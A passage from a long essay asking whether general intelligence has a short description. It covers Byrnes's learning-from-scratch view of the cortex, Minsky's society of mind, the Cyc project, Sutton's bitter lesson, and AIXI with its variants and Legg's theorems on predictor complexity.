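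The list is not strong evidence for variety either. Marcus, Marblestone and Dean described routing and gain control (adjusting how strongly neurons respond) as common to many areas, so these don't distinguish one area from another. The different functions on the list also need not come from different mechanisms. Engineers have trained transformers, a single type of neural network, to produce text, images, music and commands for robots. One learning algorithm can therefore acquire very different skills from different data, as uniformity requires, but this doesn't show how the cortex works.

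The dispute also matters less for description length than it seems to. Ten basic computations could each be short, and a brain that used all ten might take only a few times as long to describe as one that used a single algorithm.

### Learning from scratch

Byrnes now relies mainly on a different hypothesis, which doesn't require cortical areas to be alike. He proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume "learns from scratch", meaning that those parts at first produce signals no more useful to the animal than random ones, and become useful only as they learn. He includes the whole cortex, the striatum (part of the basal ganglia) and the cerebellum, and compares them to a neural network with random initial connections or an empty memory store. The exceptions are mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, which he thinks work from birth.

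A part of the brain that learns from scratch still has innate learning rules, rules for producing output, a large-scale wiring plan and settings such as learning speed, which may change with age, so it is not a blank slate. Byrnes stresses that none of this has to be simple. The cortex could have 50,000 very different learning algorithms in 50,000 places and still learn from scratch. He doesn't believe that it does, and the size of the genome is evidence against it. If all 500 million bits of functional DNA went to those algorithms, each would get 10,000 bits, or about 31 lines of code.

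Learning from scratch is also compatible with innate behavior. In a hypothetical example from Byrnes, a bird's brainstem can detect whether a song sounds right but has no instructions for singing it. Other parts of the brain learn to sing it by trial and error. Every bird of the species learns the right song, so biologists would rightly call the song innate, although the genome encodes only the standard for recognizing it and the learning algorithm.

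He gives four kinds of evidence:

- Useful behavior in newborns seems to come from outside the cortex. He cites a 2023 paper by Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who argue that the cortex has no control over movements of the eyes, face, head and limbs at birth and gains it slowly over the first year and beyond.
- If the cortex is uniform, it almost has to learn from scratch, since it is hard to see how else the same algorithm could end up doing vision in one place and language in another.
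- Some brain circuits appear to mix their inputs at random, and any circuit that reads a random mixture has to learn what the signals mean.
- Assuming the hypothesis has helped him explain many facts about the brain and behavior without reaching a dead end.

The evidence from newborns is hard to interpret, as Byrnes acknowledges. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, because babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music. Even a real skill might be learned, since a three-month-old has been awake for about four million seconds and learning could begin in the womb. A clear refutation would need a useful behavior that depends on the cortex and that the animal had no chance to learn.

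Random mixing is the most specific of his arguments. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, neurons that combine incoming signals. Specifying just one bit for each would take 6.25 gigabytes, eight times the length of the genome. As with the connectome, the genome can't list the connections, but it could still contain a rule for generating them. The better evidence comes from fruit flies, where genetically identical animals have different connections in a structure similar to the cerebellum. Byrnes isn't sure that the same holds for vertebrates. He believes that many areas of the neocortex also have mixing cells, but some don't, so this argument can't cover the entire cortex.

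Byrnes says his confidence comes mostly from the success of his explanations. That success is weaker evidence for outsiders than for him, because they can't easily tell whether a framework explains many facts because it is true or because it is flexible.

Many researchers disagree with him. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker think that the mind has innate modules for particular tasks. Others speak of "evolutionary pretraining", meaning that the cortex starts life with useful connections, like the networks of Shuvaev and colleagues, which recognized digits before any training. Byrnes objects that Zador, in arguing for innate behavior, treats the brain as a whole and never considers that the cortex might differ from the brainstem. The objection is fair, because a colt that walks within hours of birth shows only that some part of its brain has innate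 skills, and that part need not be the cortex.

If Byrnes is right, the genome describes the cortex as a learner with no ready-made knowledge. He also thinks the learner must be fairly simple, because it has to exploit very general regularities, such as that patterns recur and that things are made of other things. He can't see how a collection of special-purpose tricks could have invented quantum mechanics, which resembles nothing in our ancestors' surroundings. This is a good argument that some part of human learning is general, but it doesn't limit how much other machinery that part needs. Physicists also had centuries of accumulated mathematics to work with.

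Byrnes also argues that much of the variation between areas is unnecessary, since infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage. But according to Makin and Krakauer, most infants who have strokes don't recover fully, which suggests that the variation matters more than he thinks.

### What the evidence supports

The claim that the neocortex has similar anatomy throughout is largely correct if it allows for local modifications. All the human areas in the 2023 atlas have the same broad classes of cell, but the areas are not identical, and the primary visual cortex differs most from the rest.

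The evidence that cortical areas perform similar computations is good only for the primary sensory areas. The ferret experiments support the claim for those areas, and even Makin and Krakauer accept a version of it. The visual cortex of blind people responds to grammar, which hints that the similarity extends further. But no one has rewired a frontal area or shown that the areas for planning and language learn by the same rules as the sensory ones, so uniform computation across the whole neocortex is a plausible hypothesis that hasn't been properly tested.

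The evidence doesn't show that the cortex's algorithm is sufficient for general intelligence. Rockel and colleagues found about as many neurons per strip of cortex in mice as in humans. If the mouse cortex runs the same algorithm as ours, something else must account for the difference in intelligence, perhaps size, wiring or culture. The neocortex also depends on other structures. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Most of his neocortex remained and he still scored well on intelligence tests, but he could no longer form lasting memories of new facts and events. Byrnes counts the hippocampus as a variant of cortex that runs a similar algorithm, but Molaison's memory loss shows that the right variants have to be in the right places. The cerebellum, by contrast, seems to be dispensable, since some people born without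 one live independently and hold jobs.

A single cortical algorithm would shorten the description of a brain, but nobody can say by how much without knowing the length of that algorithm. The size of the genome doesn't settle whether the cortex is uniform. In 2016 Matthew Glasser and colleagues divided each half of the human cortex into 180 areas. Five hundred million bits would be enough to give each of the 180 areas its own algorithm of about 8,700 lines of code.

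The wiring plan between the areas, which Byrnes treats as an exception to uniformity, need not be long. One half of the cortex has 180 areas, so there are 180 × 179, or 32,220, possible one-way connections between them. Recording whether each one exists takes 32,220 bits, or about 4 kilobytes. A thousand areas would need only about a million bits, equivalent to some 3,100 lines of code. If the areas share a learning algorithm, nearly all the uncertainty about the length of the cortex's design therefore comes from that algorithm and its settings, which no one has yet written down.

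## The case that intelligence is many mechanisms and much knowledge

The brain has many different parts, and a competent adult knows an enormous amount. People who doubt that intelligence has a short description usually cite one of these facts, but each fact is evidence against a short learning program only to the extent that the variety or the knowledge is innate.

### Minsky's society of mind

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, came to distrust single principles while building a robot. In the late 1960s, as Singh (2003) recounts in *Examining the Society of Mind*, Minsky, Seymour Papert and their students gave a computer a camera and a mechanical hand so that it could copy structures made of children's blocks. They had to write hundreds of small programs, and no method worked well by itself. The robot could rarely make out an object's shape by vision alone and also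 needed knowledge of which objects were likely to be in view.

Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) describes the mind as a huge collection of "agents", each about as simple as a computer subroutine. One kind of agent, the K-line, records which other agents were active when a person solved a problem, and switches them on again when a similar problem comes up. In the section *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, Minsky writes that "there is no trick" that makes people intelligent. He argues that intelligence comes from having many different methods, all imperfect, so that the mind can switch to another when one fails.

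Much of this diversity isn't innate. Minsky lists eight sources of it, but only two are clearly inherited: a set of instinctive "protominds", and machinery left over from fish, amphibians, reptiles and earlier mammals. Some of the others come from language and culture, and some develop during life, such as the many ways a person learns to reach each kind of goal. A single learning program could acquire thousands of such methods. For instance, the rule for forming K-lines could be short even if a person ends up with millions of them.

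Minsky's anatomical evidence is more relevant to innate design. In an interview with Web of Stories, he says that the index of a big neurology book lists perhaps 200 or more parts of the brain with different functions. Friends in neuroscience told him that these parts have almost the same structure and differ mainly in their connections. He replies that one could also call all people almost the same, since they are all between four and eight feet tall, but the differences are what matter. This is a fair warning against inferring similar computation from similar tissue, but it's no safer to infer different computation from different tissue. Nielsen objects in Neural Networks and Deep Learning that regions with different structures and functions may still follow common principles, and that nobody has argued convincingly that they don't.

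Minsky also complains in the interview that psychologists looked for three principles of learning "rather than three or four hundred". If each of 400 principles took 100 lines of code, the program would have 40,000 lines, which is within Carmack's estimate for AGI. So even if Minsky is right that there is no single trick, the program could still be short by the standards of people who call intelligence simple. Nobody knows how many agents a mind needs, and Singh noted in 2003 that few people had tried to implement much of the theory.

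### Human universals

Evolutionary psychologists have found certain complex behaviors in every known culture. Nielsen's examples are the taboo on incest between mother and son, music and dance, and features of language such as verbs, pronouns and swear words. Many behaviors also depend on particular brain areas, which are in similar places in everyone. Some people conclude that each behavior evolved separately and so needs its own explanation.

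But these are behaviors of people who have already learned a great deal, and people everywhere could learn the same things because they live in similar conditions. Everyone knows that fire burns, for example, without needing a gene for it. A consistent location in the brain doesn't prove that a mechanism is innate either. In 2007 the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen pointed out that reading depends on nearly the same patch of visual cortex in readers of very different scripts. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, so that patch can't have evolved for reading.

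Some universals probably have an innate basis, but that basis may take few bits to describe. In 1891 Edward Westermarck proposed that people feel a sexual aversion to those they lived with closely in early childhood. If he was right, a simple rule accounts for much of the incest taboo, and the genome doesn't need to describe mothers, sons or marriage.

### Knowledge as the source of competence

Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, argue that programs perform well mainly because they know a lot about their subject. Edward Feigenbaum had helped to create expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. One of them, Dendral, worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. In a typical problem, it had to find how the atoms in the formula C₂₀H₄₃N were connected:

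| Knowledge added | Structures still possible |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom forms | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectra | 1,284,792 |
| Basic chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for interpreting magnetic resonance data | 1 |

Picking one structure out of 43 million takes about 25 bits. The last set of rules, applied to the measurements, supplied 20 of those bits, which left Dendral few structures to search.

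Lenat and Feigenbaum therefore think it is a mistake to look for the "Maxwell's Equations of Thought", a counterpart to the few equations governing electricity and magnetism. Lenat gives another reason in *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*. Physicists succeeded by separating the laws of nature from the initial state of the world and concentrating on the laws. AI researchers who imitate them concentrate on methods of inference and neglect the knowledge that a mind starts with.

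Lenat and Feigenbaum's position is closer than it sounds to the claim that intelligence is simple, because they also propose that intelligence needs no sophisticated, undiscovered mechanism. In their view, strategies for reasoning are just more knowledge, which a standard program can apply, so the program is short and the data is large. Their main disagreement with people who believe in a simple learning algorithm is that they think programmers have to enter much of the data by hand.

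Lenat and Feigenbaum argue that a system that knows little also learns slowly. Lenat's program AM started with about 100 mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb. It produced many surprises, but its small stock of starting knowledge ultimately limited it. Lenat and Feigenbaum say that babies, who seem to be a counterexample, are born with brains whose structure suits them to learning and senses that already pick out edges, shapes and motion.

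### How Cyc fared

In 1984 Lenat began Cyc, a project to write out human common sense in a form that a computer could reason with. He and Feigenbaum predicted in 1987 that fewer than a million frames (structured entries about concepts) would make a significant difference to performance, and that writing them would take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. One estimate behind the million-frame figure came from Minsky, who supposed that people store four long-term memories an hour for the 200,000 hours until adulthood, or 800,000 in total. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected that once Cyc contained enough knowledge, it would learn faster by reading, and eventually do its own research.

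*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) explains how the staff chose what to enter. They looked for places where a writer relied on the reader's common sense, as in "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet". A reader knows that "its" refers to the horse, because horses have heads and barns don't. The staff then generalized each fact as far as they could, for example to "animals have heads". It would take about a hundred million statements to say that a moose is not a mouse, and so on for every pair of the 10,000 most common kinds of living things. The staff instead entered the standard biological classification and a single rule, which assumes that no creature belongs to two groups unless one group includes the other.

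Even so, Cyc took 2,000 person-years over four decades, ten times the predicted labor. According to a history by Yuxi Liu, quoted in mjtsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), it grew to about 30 million assertions and cost $200 million, but never began to learn by itself, which Lenat had predicted it would. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes two commercial uses of Cyc, a system that let doctors search for patients with a particular history and another that spotted a possible case of insider dealing because two people had once sat next to each other at work. Liu found that all the known commercial uses relied on standard methods, and found no evidence that Cyc's supposed intelligence gave it an advantage.

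The idea that a standard program could do all the reasoning also worked poorly in practice. Cyc had a general theorem prover, which could in principle derive anything that followed from its assertions. Lenat switched it off after finding that more than a million queries in a row had used it as a last resort and run out of time. Cyc relied instead on special-purpose reasoners, such as one that applies the quadratic formula and another that balances chemical equations. It had 20 of them in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. These reasoners resemble Minsky's society of agents, but they only made Cyc faster, since the theorem prover could eventually have reached the same conclusions. They are evidence that a short program for reasoning may be hopelessly slow, but not that no such program exists.

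Cyc tested whether hand-written logic would lead to a machine that could learn for itself. The experiment failed, but its failure is compatible with Lenat and Feigenbaum's broader claim that competence requires a lot of knowledge. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment" and blames its reliance on logic. Marcus writes in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023* that someone still has to get machines to represent and reason about common sense, even if Cyc isn't the way to do it.

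Cyc's size also suggests that common sense is mostly learned. If the 500 million bits of functional DNA contained nothing but Cyc's 30 million assertions, each would get about 17 bits, fewer than the 20 needed to pick a single term from a vocabulary of a million. Compression would help, since many assertions resemble one another, but the genome also has to specify a body. If common sense is as large as Lenat came to believe, children must acquire nearly all of it after birth, using a much smaller innate mechanism.

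### Methods and contents

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), granted that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, because they reflect an endlessly complex world. He therefore thought programmers should build in only general methods, mainly search and learning, that can discover ideas about space, objects or other people, rather than build in their own. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, programs full of human knowledge had done well at first but then lost to general methods running on faster computers.

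An essay in the magazine Asterisk says that many AI researchers had accepted this lesson by around 2020. Large language models have since become the clearest example. They start with random connection strengths and have learned far more common sense from text than Cyc's staff ever wrote down. Lenat and Feigenbaum had put "If only our neural net were big enough" in a 1987 list of vain hopes. In 2023, Lenat and Marcus complained that ChatGPT said Romeo kills himself at the end of the play but couldn't say whether he dies during it. Newer models rarely make such mistakes.

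Language models learn from text that people wrote, and a trained model is far larger than the program that trains it. So Lenat and Feigenbaum were right about the need for knowledge but wrong that learning couldn't supply it. Sutton's examples show that methods with less built-in knowledge tend to do better as computers get faster, but they don't show how short a general learning method can be.

### The steering subsystem

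Sutton's distinction doesn't explain away the innate variety in the brain. The parts that look least uniform are the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small region that controls hunger, body temperature and other basic functions. In *Two subsystems*, last revised in January 2026, Byrnes calls them the "steering subsystem" to distinguish them from the parts that learn from scratch.

Byrnes compares the contents of the brain's steering circuits to what programmers call business logic, meaning code that carries out specific practical requirements, such as attaching an extra form to tax returns from Texas. The genome likewise has to specify which muscles contract when a person vomits, and it has to make a hungry animal find food rewarding and become less fertile. The steering circuits also send the signals that train the rest of the brain. A squirrel and a human may have similar learning algorithms,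 but the squirrel's brainstem might reward it for burying nuts, and the human's for gaining social status.

The steering subsystem even needs its own senses. A mouse runs away when a dark shape expands above it, because the shape may be a bird of prey. The genome can't connect this reaction to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns from scratch and nobody can say in advance which of its neurons will represent such a shape. The mouse instead detects the shape with the superior colliculus, a separate visual center in the brainstem.

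Surveys of cell types are consistent with this. A 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, described in Asterisk, found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. In the same year, Kimberly Siletti and colleagues sorted more than three million cells from human brains into 461 clusters and 3,313 finer groups, and found that the neurons of the midbrain and hindbrain were highly diverse. A part of the brain with hundreds of separate instincts needs many types of cell, whereas a part that only has to learn can repeat a few types many times. But the number of cell types doesn't directly measure how many bits of the genome are used to specify them.

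Nobody has measured the steering subsystem's share of the genome, but it can be estimated roughly. Suppose the genome had to specify whether each of the 3,313 groups of cells connects to each of the others and to itself. That would take 3,313², or about 11 million bits. Humans have about 1,600 genes that switch other genes on and off, and specifying which of them are active in each group would take another 5 million bits. The total of 16 million bits is about 3% of the functional DNA, or 50,000 lines of code. This estimate covers the whole brain, but it leaves out the strength and exact placement of connections and how the cells behave, so the true figure could be several times larger. Even so, the variety of cells in the steering subsystem doesn't require a design of hundreds of millions of bits.

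### Whether general intelligence needs human drives

Byrnes separates the parts of the steering subsystem that may be essential for general intelligence from those that only make a mind human. He puts hunger, disgust, fear of spiders and the social instincts in the second group. He notes that some sociopaths seem to lack several social instincts but understand language and the world perfectly well. Similarly, some people who are born unable to feel pain have normal intelligence. But each of these people lacks only one or a few drives, so the cases don't show that a mind could learn without any.

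Byrnes has three candidates for the essential group. The first is curiosity, which he thinks a learner needs early on, before it has learned that seeking out new information is useful. The second is a drive to pay attention to people, speech or technology. Without it, a curious machine might spend forever finding patterns in the shapes of clouds. The third is help setting up the learning system, for example by sending the right reward and error signals to each part.

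Engineers may not need to program all of this. When people train a language model on books and conversations, their choice of data focuses it on human affairs, which partly replaces an innate interest in speech. Curiosity could be a short rule, such as a reward for improving one's predictions. The third candidate is the hardest to assess, because Byrnes describes it only vaguely. Asterisk reports that he expects the brain to use perhaps hundreds to thousands of training signals. If a general learner needs most of them, its program has to include much of the steering subsystem.

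If it needs only a few, the program could be much shorter than the innate design of a human brain. Byrnes also considers this a danger, because nobody yet knows how to write the circuits behind sympathy and guilt, and developers could build a capable machine without them.

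## AIXI and what an ideal agent defined in one line shows

The arguments from the genome, evolution and the cortex start from the human brain, while the argument from AIXI starts from mathematics. AIXI is a one-line definition of an agent meant to learn and act as well as possible in any environment a computer could simulate. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, by combining a theory of how to predict data from an unknown source with a theory of how to choose actions when the probabilities are known.

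### Predicting with every program at once

The theory of prediction comes from the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1964. Take a universal computer U and toss a coin to choose each bit of its program. A particular program p of ℓ(p) bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ(p)), so every extra bit halves a program's chances. The probability that the computer's output starts with the string x is

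ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum runs over all programs whose output starts with x. This is Solomonoff's prior. To predict the next bit, Solomonoff induction compares ξ(x0) with ξ(x1), the probabilities of the two possible continuations. Programs that don't match the data so far drop out, and among the rest, the short ones count for more.

The calculation is easy to do by hand in a toy language where every program encodes a block of bits that the computer prints over and over. An extra bit follows each bit of the block and marks whether the block continues or ends, so a block of n bits takes a program of 2n bits. The sequence 010101… repeats the block 01, which takes a program of four bits, so the sequence has a weight of 1/16.

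Now suppose the computer has printed 0101. The block 01 fits, with a weight of 16/256, and so does the block 0101, with a weight of 1/256. Both continue with a 0. Longer blocks that begin with 0101 have a combined weight of 1/256, half of which continues with 0 and half with 1. No other block fits. The probability of a 0 is therefore (16 + 1 + ½)/18, or 35/36. The same method gives the other predictions:

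| Bits seen so far | Actual next bit | Probability given to it |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 01 | 0 | 3/4 |
| 010 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 0101 | 0 | 35/36 |
| 01010 | 1 | 137/140 |
| 010101 | 0 | 547/548 |

After a single 0, the method predicts another 0, because "repeat 0" is the shortest program that fits. It corrects this mistake almost at once.

Solomonoff's prior includes every program for a universal computer, not just those that repeat a block. No algorithm can calculate it exactly, because there is no general method for telling whether a program that has printed nothing so far will ever print anything.

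Solomonoff proved in 1978 that his method makes only a limited amount of error, however long the sequence. Suppose the data comes from a probability distribution μ that some program can compute. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, states the result for sequences of bits as

Σ E[(ξₜ − μₜ)²] ≤ ½ ln 2 × K(μ) + a constant

Here ξₜ is the predicted probability that bit t is a 0, μₜ is the true probability, and E is the average over the sequences that μ could produce. The sum covers infinitely many predictions, but the right-hand side is finite, so the errors must shrink towards zero. If the true source takes 1,000 bits to describe, the squared errors add up to at most about 347, plus the constant.

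The proof is short when the source always produces the same sequence. Let a be the probability that the method gives to the bit that actually comes next. The squared error (1 − a)² is never larger than −½ ln a. The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product of the probabilities, and that product can't fall below 2^(−K), the weight of the shortest program that prints the sequence. The squared errors therefore add up to at most ½K ln 2. In the toy example K is 4, so the limit is 1.39. The squared errors in the table add up to 0.94, and later predictions add almost nothing.

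Hutter derives a similar limit on wrong guesses. If a program of 1,000 bits generates the sequence, a predictor using Solomonoff's prior will guess wrong at most about 1,400 times. The limit grows in proportion to the complexity of the source, so a predictor with a short definition may still need a lot of experience to learn a complicated world. This fits the view that the learning program is short even though the mind it produces is large.

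### The AIXI equation

AIXI adds actions to this. The agent and its environment take turns. In cycle k the agent takes an action aₖ, and the environment returns an observation oₖ, such as a camera image, and a number rₖ, the reward. A chess-playing agent might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives this version of the equation:

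aₖ = arg max_aₖ Σ_oₖrₖ … max_aₘ Σ_oₘrₘ [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum covers every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. The equation is easiest to read from right to left:

- q is a program that could be the environment. When the universal computer U runs q on the agent's actions, it prints the observations and rewards that would follow. Only programs that match everything that has happened so far count.
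- ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, and 2^(−ℓ(q)) is its weight, as in Solomonoff's prior.
- rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward from now until m, the last cycle of the agent's life.
- Each Σ over an observation and a reward averages over what the environment might return in that cycle.
- Each max picks the best action for a later cycle, given what the agent will have seen by then.
- "arg max" picks the current action that begins the best plan.

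For example, suppose that two programs fit an agent's history, one of 100 bits and one of 102. The shorter one has four times the weight, so their probabilities are 80% and 20%. Pressing the left button gives a reward of 0.5 in both programs. Pressing the right button gives nothing in the shorter program and 1 in the longer one. With one cycle left, the right button yields 0.2 on average, so AIXI presses the left one. With ten cycles left, always pressing left yields 5. Trying the right button first, then pressing whichever button is better, yields 10 with probability 20% and 4.5 with probability 80%. The average is 5.6, so AIXI tries the right button.

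AIXI's equation contains no separate rule for curiosity. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, points out that AIXI explores when it expects the information to lead to more reward and stops once it is sure enough about its environment. Byrnes considers curiosity a drive that a general learner may need built in, but in AIXI it follows from planning.

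### The Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, worked with Hutter to turn the theory into a measure of intelligence. After comparing many definitions by psychologists and others, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, settled on this one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." As a formula, the intelligence of an agent π is

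Υ(π) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν)

The sum runs over all computable environments ν. V(π, ν) is the reward agent π can expect to collect in ν, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(ν) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. If the measure and AIXI use the same universal computer, no agent can score higher than AIXI, because AIXI maximizes this sum.

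Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) note that this makes it hard to build a practical test.

### The argument from AIXI

Someone who thinks that intelligence is simple can argue as follows:

1. General intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.
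2. No agent has more of this ability than AIXI.
3. The definition of AIXI takes one line.
4. Therefore intelligence is simple in essence, and engineers lack only an efficient way to approximate it.

Hutter comes close to this conclusion. On the web page for his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005), he writes that the theory reduces AI's conceptual problems "to pure computational ones". In 2012 he compared intelligence to fractals, whose endless detail comes from a formula as short as z → z² + c. He saw no reason why ideal rational behavior should not have a simple description too. But he expected models of human intelligence to be messy, and he called AIXI more a formal definition than an algorithm.

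Defining a solution can be much easier than finding one. Perfect chess also has a one-line definition, which is to choose the move with the best guaranteed result against every possible reply. That definition translates into a short program, although it would take far too long to finish. No such program exists for AIXI. According to Hutter, AIXI is only "limit-computable", meaning that a program can keep revising its guess about the best action and will eventually settle on the right one, but nobody can tell when it has. We therefore can't infer directly from AIXI's one-line definition how long a program for general intelligence has to be.

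### AIXItl

Hutter also defined AIXItl, a version that a computer can run. It considers every program of up to l bits and gives each one at most t steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward that will follow, and AIXItl accepts the estimate only if it has a proof that the program never overestimates. It then takes the action with the highest accepted estimate.

Hutter shows that AIXItl is at least as intelligent, by his ordering of agents, as any agent that stays within the same limits on program length and computation time and comes with a proof that it never overestimates its future reward. The proof requirement excludes neural networks and probably brains.

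The program for AIXItl is short and would probably fit into the 10,000 lines that Chollet discussed. It needs a universal computer, a system of logic and a proof checker, and programmers have written proof checkers in a few hundred lines. So if someone could write a much longer AGI program and prove that its estimates were sound, AIXItl would be a short program that did at least as well.

But AIXItl takes about t × 2^l steps per cycle. If l is only 300 bits, which is less than a line of code, 2^l is about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For an agent of a thousand lines, 2^l is about 10^96,000. AIXItl is short because it leaves the whole design of the agent to a brute-force search, and "try every program" is a short instruction. So general intelligence very likely has a short description if running time doesn't matter, but the claim is interesting only for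 programs that finish in a reasonable time.

### Monte Carlo AIXI

Veness and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation*, built a version that runs on an ordinary workstation. They replaced the set of all programs with a much smaller set of models, prediction suffix trees, which predict each bit from the bits just before it. Simpler trees get more weight, as simpler programs do in AIXI. Instead of planning exhaustively, their agent samples possible futures at random.

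The team tested the agent on nine tasks without telling it the rules. It came close to the best possible performance on eight of them:

| Task | Cycles of experience needed | Search time per action |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor of four cells | 5,000 | 0.1 seconds |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 seconds |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 seconds |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 seconds |
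| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 4.1 seconds |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 seconds |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5,000,000 | 0.1 seconds |

In the tiger task, the agent has to open one of two doors, with gold behind one and a tiger behind the other. It can listen first for a small penalty, but it hears the tiger on the correct side only 85% of the time. In the extended version, it starts sitting down and has to listen before it stands up and chooses a door. Veness and colleagues' agent earned almost 4 points per cycle in this version, while a simpler planner they tried, which doesn't build multi-step plans, lost points on average.

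The ninth task was a version of the video game *Pacman* with about 10⁶⁰ possible states, in which the agent could sense only its immediate surroundings and what was in its line of sight. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long, empty corridors. Its play improved with more experience and computation.

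These results show that one compact algorithm can learn several different games from scratch, but they are weak evidence about general intelligence because the games are tiny and the agent learned slowly. It needed half a million moves to master tic-tac-toe against an opponent that played at random. The trees could use at most the last 96 bits of history, the equivalent of about 12 characters of plain text. Veness and colleagues also chose the length of history, the planning depth and the rate of random exploration separately for each game, so they supplied a little of the design themselves.

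In 2012 Hutter wrote that it would be sensational if a single algorithm could learn hundreds of 1980s arcade games by trial and error, and he thought a variant of AIXI might do it. In 2015 DeepMind reported that one algorithm had learned 49 Atari games, many to a human level, but the algorithm used a neural network rather than an approximation of AIXI.

### Legg's theorem

AIXI can't run, AIXItl is hopelessly slow, and Legg (2006) proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no simple, computable predictor is nearly as general as Solomonoff's, at least in one precise sense. He gave predictors unlimited time, memory and data, and counted a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stops making mistakes on it.

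For any computable predictor p, it is easy to construct a sequence that p can't learn. At each step, run p on the sequence so far and write down the opposite of its prediction. The program for this sequence consists of p and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than p. If p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, then this sequence must have a complexity above n, and therefore

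K(p) ≥ n − c

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on p or n. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself.

Legg also showed that predictors only slightly longer than n bits can learn to predict every sequence that a program of up to n bits can generate. They run all programs of up to n bits and find the ones that match the data. Each predictor has a built-in count of how many of these programs print forever, which determines when it can stop waiting for the others. This count takes up nearly all of the predictor's length, and no algorithm can compute it for every n.

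A related theorem limits what can be proved about such predictors. For any consistent system of mathematical axioms, there is a limit m such that when n is above m, no particular predictor can be proved to learn all sequences of complexity up to n. If such proofs existed for large n, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one, then print the predictor it was about. The program would need only a fixed set of instructions and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits. But by the earlier theorem, the predictor has a complexity of at least about n, so for large n a program that short can't print it. Legg estimated that m is around 1,000 bits, or about three lines of code, for reasonable choices of axioms and computer.

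He concluded that very powerful prediction algorithms and agents that learn from rewards must be complex, and that developing them has to become mainly experimental. This seems to directly refute the idea that intelligence is simple. Solomonoff's predictor is exempt from the theorem only because it isn't computable.

But another of Legg's results greatly weakens this conclusion. One short predictor can learn every sequence whose nth bit, from some point on, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. After n bits, it runs all programs of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each and uses the first one that fits the data to predict the next bit. By the 300th bit, a sequence it can't learn must take about 10⁹⁰ steps or more to compute, and later bits take longer still. Legg calls such sequences practically impossible to compute, so a learner is very unlikely to meet one.

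The theorem matters more when computing time is limited. Legg notes that his proof still works for measures of complexity that include time, so any short, fast predictor will fail on some sequence whose own program is only slightly longer and slower. Modern ciphers produce such sequences in practice, turning a short key into a long stream of bits that looks random to everyone without the key. People can't predict that stream either, and we still consider them generally intelligent. The theorem therefore rules out a short program that learns everything, but general intelligence in the ordinary sense doesn't require one.

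### How a bad choice of computer can ruin AIXI

AIXI's equation contains the symbol U, which stands for a universal computer that somebody has to choose. The choice makes little difference for prediction, because by the invariance theorem it changes the limit on errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no comparable guarantee, though Hutter had hoped to prove one.

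They choose any computable policy π (a rule for acting), however foolish. They then define an environment ν that behaves normally as long as the agent follows π but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation, a state they call "hell". Then they choose a computer on which ν has a very short program and therefore a very high weight.

Suppose the weights favor ν over the normal environments by 100 to 1, and that rewards range from 0 to 1. If the agent deviates from π, its expected reward is at most 1/101, or about 0.0099, since it gets nothing in ν. AIXI therefore follows π as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. It never finds out that hell doesn't exist, because while it follows π, ν makes the same predictions as the normal environments, and no observation can lower ν's weight. Leike and Hutter call such a weighting a dogmatic prior.

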